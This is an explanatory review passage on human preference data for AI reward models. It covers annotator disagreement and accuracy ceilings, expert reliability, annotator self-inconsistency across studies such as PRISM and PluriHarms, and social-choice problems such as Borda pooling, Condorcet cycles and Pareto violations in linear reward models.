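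Majority labels usually raise the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. If 75% of people prefer A, a predictor that picks A matches one random annotator 75% of the time, the majority of three 84% of the time and the majority of five 90% of the time. More votes make it less likely that the minority's choice becomes the label. But if people are evenly split, the predictor is right half the time however many people vote. Two datasets with 63% agreement could therefore have ceilings of 63% and 85% when three people vote on each pair.

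A model's agreement with people's combined judgments also can't be compared with agreement between two people. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.40 on a quality called "Endorse", while each judge model's agreement with the experts' average was at least 0.63. The paper warns against concluding that the judge models did better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each person's peculiarities.

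Another way to estimate the ceiling is to measure the average share of annotators who chose the more popular response in each pair. With few annotators, this overestimates the ceiling, because chance alone can make one response look more popular. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs judged by panels of five designers, reports an average share of 0.741 and treats model accuracy above 0.78 as suspect. If the designers had all flipped coins, the average share would still have been about 0.69, although no predictor could have done better than 0.50.

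Inoshita tried several corrections for this bias on GoEmotions, a dataset with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. The estimated lowest possible error rate for seven emotion categories ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the method. The only firm conclusion was that at least about a third of one classifier's errors were unavoidable.

A model can also exceed the ceiling by luck. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* calculates that if the expected accuracy is 60%, scores on a 100-case test will often fall between 60% and 70%, but almost never above 80%.

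### Whether experts agree more

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained experts agree on what makes a good answer. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented mental-health messages. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. They had detailed descriptions of the scores and a 90-minute training session, and did not know which model had written a response.

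Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system to 0.295 for active listening. By a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

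The experts disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Individual scores differed from the three experts' mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points for responses about ADHD.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C cared most about the person's culture and circumstances. They also had different standards for boundaries. Expert A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, while Expert C gave high marks only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. As a result, Expert C gave 92% of the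 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues argue that training the experts further couldn't have resolved their disagreement because they held different but defensible views. This explanation fits the boundaries scores well, since random errors would not produce such a consistent gap. Still, if the instructions had specified whether a response needed an explicit reminder, the scores would have agreed more, even if the experts' opinions had not changed.

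Expert C's general outlook is less clear. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later interprets Expert C's high harm scores as greater harm. Depending on which is right, Expert C considered the responses either the most dangerous or the safest.

The study's low reliability figures are also weaker evidence of disagreement over preference pairs than they appear. The intraclass correlation falls if one expert is consistently stricter than another, but this doesn't affect which of two responses each expert prefers. If researchers turned the boundaries scores into choices, Expert C would call at least 85% of random pairs a tie and would seldom contradict the others. The sample was just three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues present the result only as proof that such disagreement can occur.

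Experts agree more on some questions than on others. In *What Users Cannot See*, the two experts had a weighted kappa of only 0.40 on "Endorse", but 0.80 on "Soothe" and 0.69 on "Reframe".

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert considered the response dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts contradicted each other in this way. The comparison favours the experts, because it includes only responses that most of them had judged alike, but the difference is large. Expertise seems to reduce disagreement when a profession agrees on what a term means, and much less when experts have to decide what a chatbot ought to do.

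### Noise or information

Much of the research on preference training treats disagreement as noise, assuming that every response has one true score that annotators perceive with random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry formula a standard way to model preferences, and includes a number that sets how noisy the labels are. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates annotators by adding random error to a true score. It says this makes roughly 30% of pairs ambiguous, which it considers realistic.

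If annotators disagree because of random errors, researchers can correct for the noise. *TripScore* (2025) does this for travel plans, on which annotators chose among three verdicts and agreed with one another 71.7% of the time. If all annotators are equally likely to make a random error, each would give the true verdict 83.9% of the time. A model that matched individual annotators 60.3% of the time would then match the true verdict 68.9% of the time. With only two verdicts, the same calculation gives the upper limit of the accuracy ceiling.

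As a check, *TripScore* also used the 83.9% figure to predict how often three annotators would all agree, closely matching the observed rate of 59.0%. This doesn't show that the minority was wrong, because the agreement rates would be the same if 83.9% of people sincerely held one opinion about each plan and the others were evenly divided between the alternatives.

The opposing view is that disagreement is information about what different people want. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something to explain rather than remove. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and recommends choosing annotators who reflect the intended users and publishing each person's judgments. The choice between these views matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one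 response about as decisively when people disagree as when they agree.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that several responses can be valid at once. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

In one study, researchers recruited Malaysians from several ethnic groups and used data from 20 of them. For each of 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, instead of choosing the best one. On 79% of the prompts, at least two people had more than one accepted response in common. Keeping only the most accepted response would discard others that a majority also accepted. On 41% of the prompts, two or more responses tied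 for the most support, so the winner would depend on an arbitrary rule.

However, the 79% figure is weak evidence of a hidden consensus. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support.

Chua and colleagues also found that people who accepted more responses were no less likely to accept ones with majority support, and argue that participants were therefore not accepting responses indiscriminately. But random acceptance would produce the same result, because the number of responses one person accepts would not affect the chance that others accept a given response. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence. In one example, about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, the most accepted response gave practical advice,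 but two of the three people also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations. The paper's examples are illustrations and don't establish how common such cases are.

The study does show that people often consider several responses acceptable, which a forced choice hides.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't show why annotators disagree. Suppose half the recorded choices favour A and half favour B. Everyone might be choosing inconsistently, half the people might always prefer A and the other half always B, or nobody might have a preference and people pick at random because they have to choose. All three situations produce the same data, however many people take part, but they call for different responses. Developers should average out random errors, but lasting differences are a reason to give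 different people different answers, and indifference is a reason to allow ties.

Their proof also shows that two kinds of evidence are missing. A tie option would show how many people have no preference, and asking the same person again would separate lasting preferences from random variation. If half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B, two different annotators disagree 50% of the time, but each repeats her own earlier choice. If everyone chooses at random, a person disagrees with her own earlier choice as often as with someone else's. In general, the more often people disagree with each other than with themselves, the more of the disagreement comes from lasting preferences.

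Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, but their argument also applies to the human studies. MultiPref let annotators mark ties, so hidden ties probably don't account for most of its diverging preferences. But the four judgments on each pair came from four different people, and Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated each response only once, so neither study measured whether annotators would repeat their judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that individual annotators are often inconsistent, so some apparent differences in taste may be judgments that the same person would not repeat.

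## How often annotators contradict themselves

Long before language models existed, social scientists found that many people answer the same question differently when asked twice. In one of the best-known studies, published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse used surveys that put the same policy questions to the same people at different times. For many respondents on many issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero, according to *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Converse called such answers non-attitudes. They come from people who have no opinion but answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

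People can also contradict themselves when a question changes form. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people would choose one bet over another, then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $95. Someone may choose the first because it nearly always pays, but ask more money for the second because a question about price draws attention to the $95. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

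Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, instead of looking up one they already had. The political scientist John Zaller had proposed a similar account in 1992. On his view, people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. The same person can then give a different answer on another day without any change in values.

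A similar reversal appears in preference data, where some of Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators scored one response higher but chose the other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) also found conflicts between scores and rankings, and collected annotators' explanations for some of them. In one example, annotators who ranked the responses called the losing one "a bit unnatural" compared with the winner. Ranking may draw attention to differences that people miss when they score each response separately.

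### Repeated scores in PRISM

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri and colleagues, looked for self-contradiction in two existing datasets, starting with PRISM. A computer program turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated the similarity of each pair of prompts, where 1 means identical, and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 if the same annotator had scored both. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale.

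They chose 15 points because that is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within an annotator's scores. This threshold is fairly low, since about a third of the differences would exceed it if they followed a bell curve around zero.

By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. The paper's appendix gives a median inconsistency rate of 56.4% per annotator, but that figure comes from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs and about 1,400 annotators. The gap is due to the different sets of pairs rather than to the use of a median. In the larger set, the rate across all pairs was 54.9%, almost the same as the median. Among the 683 pairs, only 103 of about 388 annotators had any inconsistent pair, so the median annotator's rate was zero.

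The larger set may consist mostly of pairs of different responses to the same opening message, rather than repeats, because PRISM's participants scored up to four responses to each opening message. Kirk and colleagues report 8,011 conversations, 27,172 messages and 68,371 scored responses. Every message after the first received two responses, which leaves about 30,000 responses to opening messages, or just under four each. That makes at least 42,000 pairs of responses to the same opening message, close to the 43,933 in the appendix. If these are the same pairs, most of the "inconsistencies" are people giving different scores to different responses, which PRISM was designed to collect.

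In the appendix, the inconsistency rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts have to be identical or only loosely similar (0.6). If the rate measured self-contradiction, it should have been lower for identical prompts. The 56.4% figure is therefore poor evidence that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent.

The smaller set has a milder form of the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses, so the annotator was scoring different text in the other 70. When Ghafouri and colleagues also required the responses to come from the same model, 44 remained, with scores that differed by 15 to 90 points and by 35 on average.

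They sorted the 44 cases into four classes by the content of the exchange, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

| Class | Cases | What the researchers inferred | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The annotator had no preference to report | The same reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | Several reasonable standards conflicted, and a different one came to mind each time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
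| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | The annotator misread the response or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 91 and 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | The annotator cared about the issue but had not made up their mind | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection got 63 and 85 |

These percentages describe only contradictory ratings. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that this sample cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. To calculate a rate of self-contradiction, they would also need to count the identical responses that annotators scored consistently.

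The cases are also unusually trivial. Models seldom write the same text twice unless it is very short or formulaic, so exact repeats are mostly stock replies. Eighteen of the 44 were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and eight were factual questions. The researchers classed all 18 social exchanges as non-attitudes, but an annotator with no stable opinion about a greeting may still have one about two explanations of a tax rule.

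PRISM's design could have caused some of the differences. Annotators scored each response alongside others, and matched responses could have appeared beside different alternatives. A polite greeting could deserve 100 beside a broken response and 50 beside a warmer greeting. After the opening message, both responses came from the same model, so two identical replies to a short message may have appeared together. An annotator who scored them differently was inconsistent, but not because her opinion had changed over time.

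Even a real change in an annotator's scores doesn't necessarily change their preferences. An annotator in a stricter mood may take 20 points off every response and still rank them in the same order, so the preference pairs made from those scores would stay the same.

### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The other dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. None of them rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. This gave them seven pairs of prompts and 673 cases in which one annotator had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of those cases, or 35.7%.

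That figure overstates how often annotators contradicted themselves, because many of the ratings were supposed to differ. In four of the seven pairs, which account for 392 observations, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and its partner asked for more graphic injuries. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 large differences went in the direction the researchers considered correct. Only 31 of the 392 observations (7.9%) went the wrong way by more than 15 points.

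The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are the better test. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the 281 observations differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
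| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Some pairs are more informative than others. The Goldman Sachs prompts ask different questions, one about senior executives in general and one about the chief executive, but their ratings agree because nearly everyone considered both harmless.

In the reactor pair, one prompt asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as the same dangerous request, and highlight an annotator who rated one 100 and the other 0. The annotators as a group rated the prompt about alarms 15 points higher. Random contradictions would tend to cancel out across about 90 people, so a shared difference suggests that many of them saw a real distinction between ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage,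 and maximising output, which can sound like engineering.

The two prompts about reverse-engineering give the clearest evidence of unstable judgment. Their average ratings were almost equal, yet more than a fifth of annotators rated them over 30 points apart. Some may have had a reason, since one prompt rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asks for "detailed steps". But if so, that difference must have led about as many people to rate the first prompt higher as to rate it lower. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and according to the paper, independent validation would strengthen the result.

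The researchers also surveyed 15 people with reworded versions of the prompts. Two people gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

### Whether filtering changes the verdict

A developer might remove annotators who are less consistent than others. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts.

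They could not use repeat ratings to decide whom to remove, so they used a ratio. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts, the researchers calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings

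A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1.

But the prompts within a theme differ. One request about privacy may be innocent and another may be part of a plan to stalk someone. An annotator who rates them 5 and 95 is making a sensible distinction that raises her ratio, while one who rates everything about privacy near 80 gets a low ratio even if she reads the prompts carelessly. The ratio measures how uniformly people judge a subject, not whether they would give the same prompt the same rating again.

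This changes how to read the paper's finding that annotators in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency goes together with more permissive judgments and is not neutral noise. The same pattern could arise if strict annotators treat a whole subject as dangerous while others judge case by case. Removing the less consistent half would also raise the overall average by only about half of those 13 points.

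The 18.6% is uncertain too. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and recorded their majority verdicts. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Since keeping the less consistent half also changed verdicts, much of the effect may come from drawing small panels from a smaller group rather than from removing unreliable people. The simulation also doesn't show which verdicts are better.

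Annotators' age, education, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the paper's ratio. The theme explained over four times as much as the annotator's identity. Developers therefore probably can't fix inconsistency, at least as this ratio measures it, by screening out a certain type of person.

### Inattention and random error

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the contradictions. They note that PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators could tell clearly harmful prompts from harmless ones. Inattention should have affected those easy judgments as well as the reworded pairs. This is a reasonable argument against complete disengagement, but it doesn't rule out lapses. An annotator can pass every check and still skim one prompt in ten, and easy prompts remain easy to judge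 when skimmed.

Their reply for PRISM is weaker. They argue that inattention can't explain why contradictions about generic content were non-attitudes while those about value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences. But they used the type of content to classify the contradictions. For example, they classed a contradictory score for a greeting as a non-attitude because they could not imagine a preference about greetings. So the association comes largely from their rule, although they say they did not apply it mechanically. They also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

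Another objection is that reward models already allow for error, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts probabilities and random mistakes tend to average out over many judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the errors they describe are systematic. A technical phrase that makes a request sound more dangerous will do so for many annotators, so collecting more of their ratings will not remove the effect. Ghafouri and colleagues are open to statistical models that represent such effects explicitly, but they do not build one or test whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent judgments would produce a better reward model.

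Repeating questions would not catch every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own answers every time, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste even though they were answering different questions.

### Asking people to choose again

A more direct test has people choose between the same two responses on separate occasions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used this test in a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, a model wrote one response using the participant's personal information and one without it. Participants either chose the response they would rather receive and said whether it was slightly or much better, or said the two were about the same.

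Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

| First preference | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Nearly a third of the preferences had changed three days later. This is a better measure of self-contradiction than the PRISM figures, because the same person judged the same responses to the same question both times. The researchers had also selected pairs in which the personal information made a substantial difference, so the responses were not near-copies of each other.

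With only 75 comparisons, the 68.0% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and probably more because only ten people took part. The difference between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance. The 24 changes also include cases in which someone moved to "about the same", which is a weaker contradiction than choosing the other response.

These results imply that accuracy has a ceiling even when predicting one person's choices. If her choices vary, even a predictor that knew everything about her would sometimes be wrong, and the limits for two annotators also apply to one annotator who answers twice. If people repeat 73.9% of their strong preferences, the ceiling for predicting those preferences is between about 74% and 85%, though ties make this calculation approximate. The reward model in the same study predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, close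 to the rate at which participants repeated them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger repeat test, which used moral choices instead of chatbot responses. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, making 60 comparisons per session in up to five sessions over at most two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a new order each time. The researchers analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

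On average, participants departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were more consistent when almost every characteristic favoured the same patient than when the advantages were divided. These percentages look lower than the chatbot study's partly because that study measured how often a preference changed from one answer to another. If someone gives her less common answer 20% of the time, two of her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), which matches the share of preferences that changed in the chatbot study. On the easiest comparisons, two answers would differ about 11% of the time.

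The attention checks and the number of sessions make inattention a less convincing explanation here. The cohort may even be more consistent than most people, since it excludes everyone who dropped out early. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had already used a similar design, with ten sessions over two weeks.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see how their reasoning changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer characteristics over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. A changed answer can therefore mean that someone settled on a simpler rule, reconsidered, or was tired. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow the considered changes and ignore the arbitrary ones, but the choices alone often don't show whether a change was considered or arbitrary.

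Some judgments are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This standard is lenient, since one point on a preference scale is enough to turn a slight preference into a tie. But the result suggests that people can compare texts fairly reliably, and that at least some of the instability in preferences comes from deciding which differences matter.

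None of these studies shows how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from people who would contradict themselves if asked again. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another slightly more often than the ten chatbot users agreed with themselves, but the two groups had different instructions and judged different responses. Researchers would need both rates for the same pairs of responses. The chatbot study can't provide them, because each person judged responses to her own questions and nobody else judged them.

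Collecting repeat judgments is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. On a project with 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate individual consistency, but that is too few for a precise figure. An annotator who repeats her choices 80% of the time could score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats by luck. The project's 500 repeats together would be enough to estimate its overall consistency to within about four percentage points.

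## How many judgments are combined into one score

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when annotators disagree about it, so developers must combine the annotators' judgments. Any method of doing so is a voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that the usual training loss implements one such rule, the Borda count, even when its designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

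### Majority labels and pooled judgments

Developers can train the reward model on the majority vote for each pair. Alternatively, they can pool the judgments by keeping every annotator's choice as a separate training example and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all of them.

With two responses, both methods rank the same one higher, but the majority label doesn't record the size of the majority, so a three-to-one vote counts as much as a unanimous one. With three or more responses, the two methods can also rank them differently.

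Pooled fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the number of comparisons each response wins when every voter compares it with every rival. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, credit this theorem to Siththaranjan and colleagues. The theorem holds because, at the scores that minimise the loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

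This argument requires that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others, and that every response is compared with the same mix of responses. It also requires that no response or group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. Otherwise, the winners' scores would rise without limit unless training penalised large scores.

Real datasets meet these conditions only roughly. HelpSteer2 has two responses to each prompt, so each response is compared with only one other. A reward model trained on it combines judgments across prompts by learning which kinds of response people tend to prefer. The theorem may still describe how the model ranks those kinds, but they may not all be compared with the same mix of alternatives.

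### How a majority's favourite can lose

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of five people ranking three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the Condorcet winner, meaning a majority prefers it to each of the other colours.

Each person's ranking gives three comparisons, for 15 in total. Red wins 7, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Fitting one set of scores to all 15 comparisons therefore puts red highest at about 1.55, followed by blue at about 1.24 and green at 0.

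| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 5 of 5 (100%) | 82% |
| Blue or green | 3 of 5 (60%) | 78% |
| Red or blue | 2 of 5 (40%) | 58% |

The scores rank red above blue, although most people prefer blue. Red's unanimous win over green raises its score, and the same score is used to compare it with blue. Ranking red first matches 10 of the 15 judgments, while ranking blue first, red second and green third would match 11. Minimising the loss therefore gives a lower pairwise accuracy than the highest possible for these judgments.

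Training a policy can magnify the mistake. If the reference model is equally likely to answer "red" or "blue" and the penalty for diverging from it is weak (β = 0.1), the trained policy answers "red" about 21 times as often as "blue".

The outcome depends on green, which nobody ranks first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about the two. Pooled fitting therefore lacks a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If developers draw the responses in each pair at random, red scores higher than blue only when green makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. Adding weak responses to a dataset can change which of two good responses scores higher.

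Majority labels give a different result. Blue wins two majority votes, red wins one and green wins none, so a reward model trained on these labels would put blue first. Ranking options by their number of majority victories is called Copeland's rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites a 2025 method by Xiao and colleagues that implements the rule by changing the weights in the Bradley–Terry loss.

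However, majority labels help only if the panels are large enough. Suppose a large population is split in the same way as the five people, and a new random panel votes each time a pair comes up. Panels of three prefer blue to red 65% of the time, but they always prefer red to green, and that is enough to keep red's score the highest. Panels of five prefer blue to red 68% of the time, and blue then gets the highest score.

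Red may still be a better compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives together with a few other basic conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result.

### When majorities form a cycle

Sometimes no option beats all the others. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red above blue above green, Bob ranks green above red above blue, and Carla ranks blue above green above red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

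No set of scores can reproduce these verdicts, because red's score would have to be higher than blue's, blue's higher than green's, and green's higher than red's. Each colour wins three of its six comparisons, so pooled fitting gives all three the same score. In practice, randomness in training would probably give one colour a slightly higher score, and a policy with a weak penalty would then favour that colour even though the verdicts don't support it.

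A cycle also prevents a reward model from reaching the accuracy ceiling. A predictor that could treat each comparison separately would match the majority every time, and so match six of the nine judgments, or 67%. Because a reward model has to use scores, it can match at most two of the three majorities, which limits it to five judgments, or 56%.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that scores can reproduce every majority verdict if and only if there is no cycle, assuming no ties. They then asked how likely cycles are when each annotator draws a ranking of n responses at random. With at least three annotators:

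probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so the probability approaches 100% exponentially as the number of responses grows. The researchers proved this for two kinds of random ranking. In the simpler one, called impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, the Luce model, each response has a weight within a fixed range, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each response with probability proportional to its weight.

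Real preferences don't fit impartial culture, the assumption that every ranking is equally likely, which Liu and colleagues themselves say is often unrealistic. Under it, two annotators would agree on a pair only 50% of the time, far less often than the InstructGPT annotators did.

The Luce model allows some responses to be better than others. Under this model, the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so a set of scores can describe the population perfectly. Cycles appear because a small panel of annotators doesn't exactly mirror the population. When there are many responses and their weights stay within a fixed range, many of them are nearly equal in quality, and a small panel's majority verdicts on those are close to coin flips. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to expect cycles in majority labels from small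 panels, but it doesn't show that a population's preferences are cyclic.

Liu and colleagues also simulated different ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. The simulation treats all divisions as equally likely, so this figure isn't an estimate for real people either. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in real data, but it predates chatbots. Testing for cycles in preferences about chatbot responses requires several people to compare at least three responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with two responses per prompt can't be used.

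Even a real cycle may not affect which response is best. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all three.

### What a reward model can represent

In the colour examples, each option could have any score. A real reward model computes the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. In the simplest case, called a linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers. This limits which combinations of scores the model can give, which creates another kind of error.

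If everyone ranks response A above response B, A has the higher Borda count, so pooled fitting with unrestricted scores never reverses a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward model can reverse a unanimous preference, which violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to reproduce the majority verdicts whenever those form a consistent ranking. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of similar losses. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in it but say the proof can be corrected.

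Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how such a reversal can happen even with one annotator. In a numerical version of their example, two numbers describe each response, and the annotator values a response at half the first number plus the second.

| Response | Embedding | Value to the annotator | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
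| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers C to B, but the fitted scores put B above C. The fit requires the squares of the reward model's weights to add up to 1. Because A's embedding is far from the other two, the comparisons with A dominate the loss. The best fit therefore puts almost all the weight on the first number in the embedding, which separates A from the others, and gets the small difference between B and C wrong.

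Reward models don't usually have this exact limit, but Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement has a similar effect. If some annotators prefer A to C and others prefer C to A, a large score gap in either direction produces a large loss on the opposing judgments.

These failures can occur even with a more complex reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that both properties can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind language models. They chose the positions of the responses in their proofs to cause the failures, so the proofs don't establish how often the failures occur.

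Nasipuri and colleagues offer some evidence from real judgments. They designed another way to fit a linear reward model and tested it on a dataset with separate labels from each annotator. The resulting model went against unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the comparison data instead of the loss. They represent each comparison as an arrow from one response's embedding to the other's. If the arrows point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, the fitted linear reward model respects every unanimous preference. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but to balance the directions they may need to give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones. So far, the result has been proved for an idealised dataset, and the procedure has not been tested.

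Pairwise majority consistency fails even with such data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of people share one set of preferences and 49% share another, this criterion requires the scores to follow the larger group completely.

Unanimity is also rare among large numbers of annotators, so Hollender and Kraiczy think their results matter most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding toxic language. A reward model that violates Pareto optimality can then give a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

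Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that a reward model's excess loss is the sum of two parts. Excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest that any predictor could reach. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from differences between responses that the model's embedding doesn't capture. The second, the agreement cost, comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit. A more detailed embedding reduces the embedding loss but can reveal more conflicts among annotators, which increases the agreement cost.

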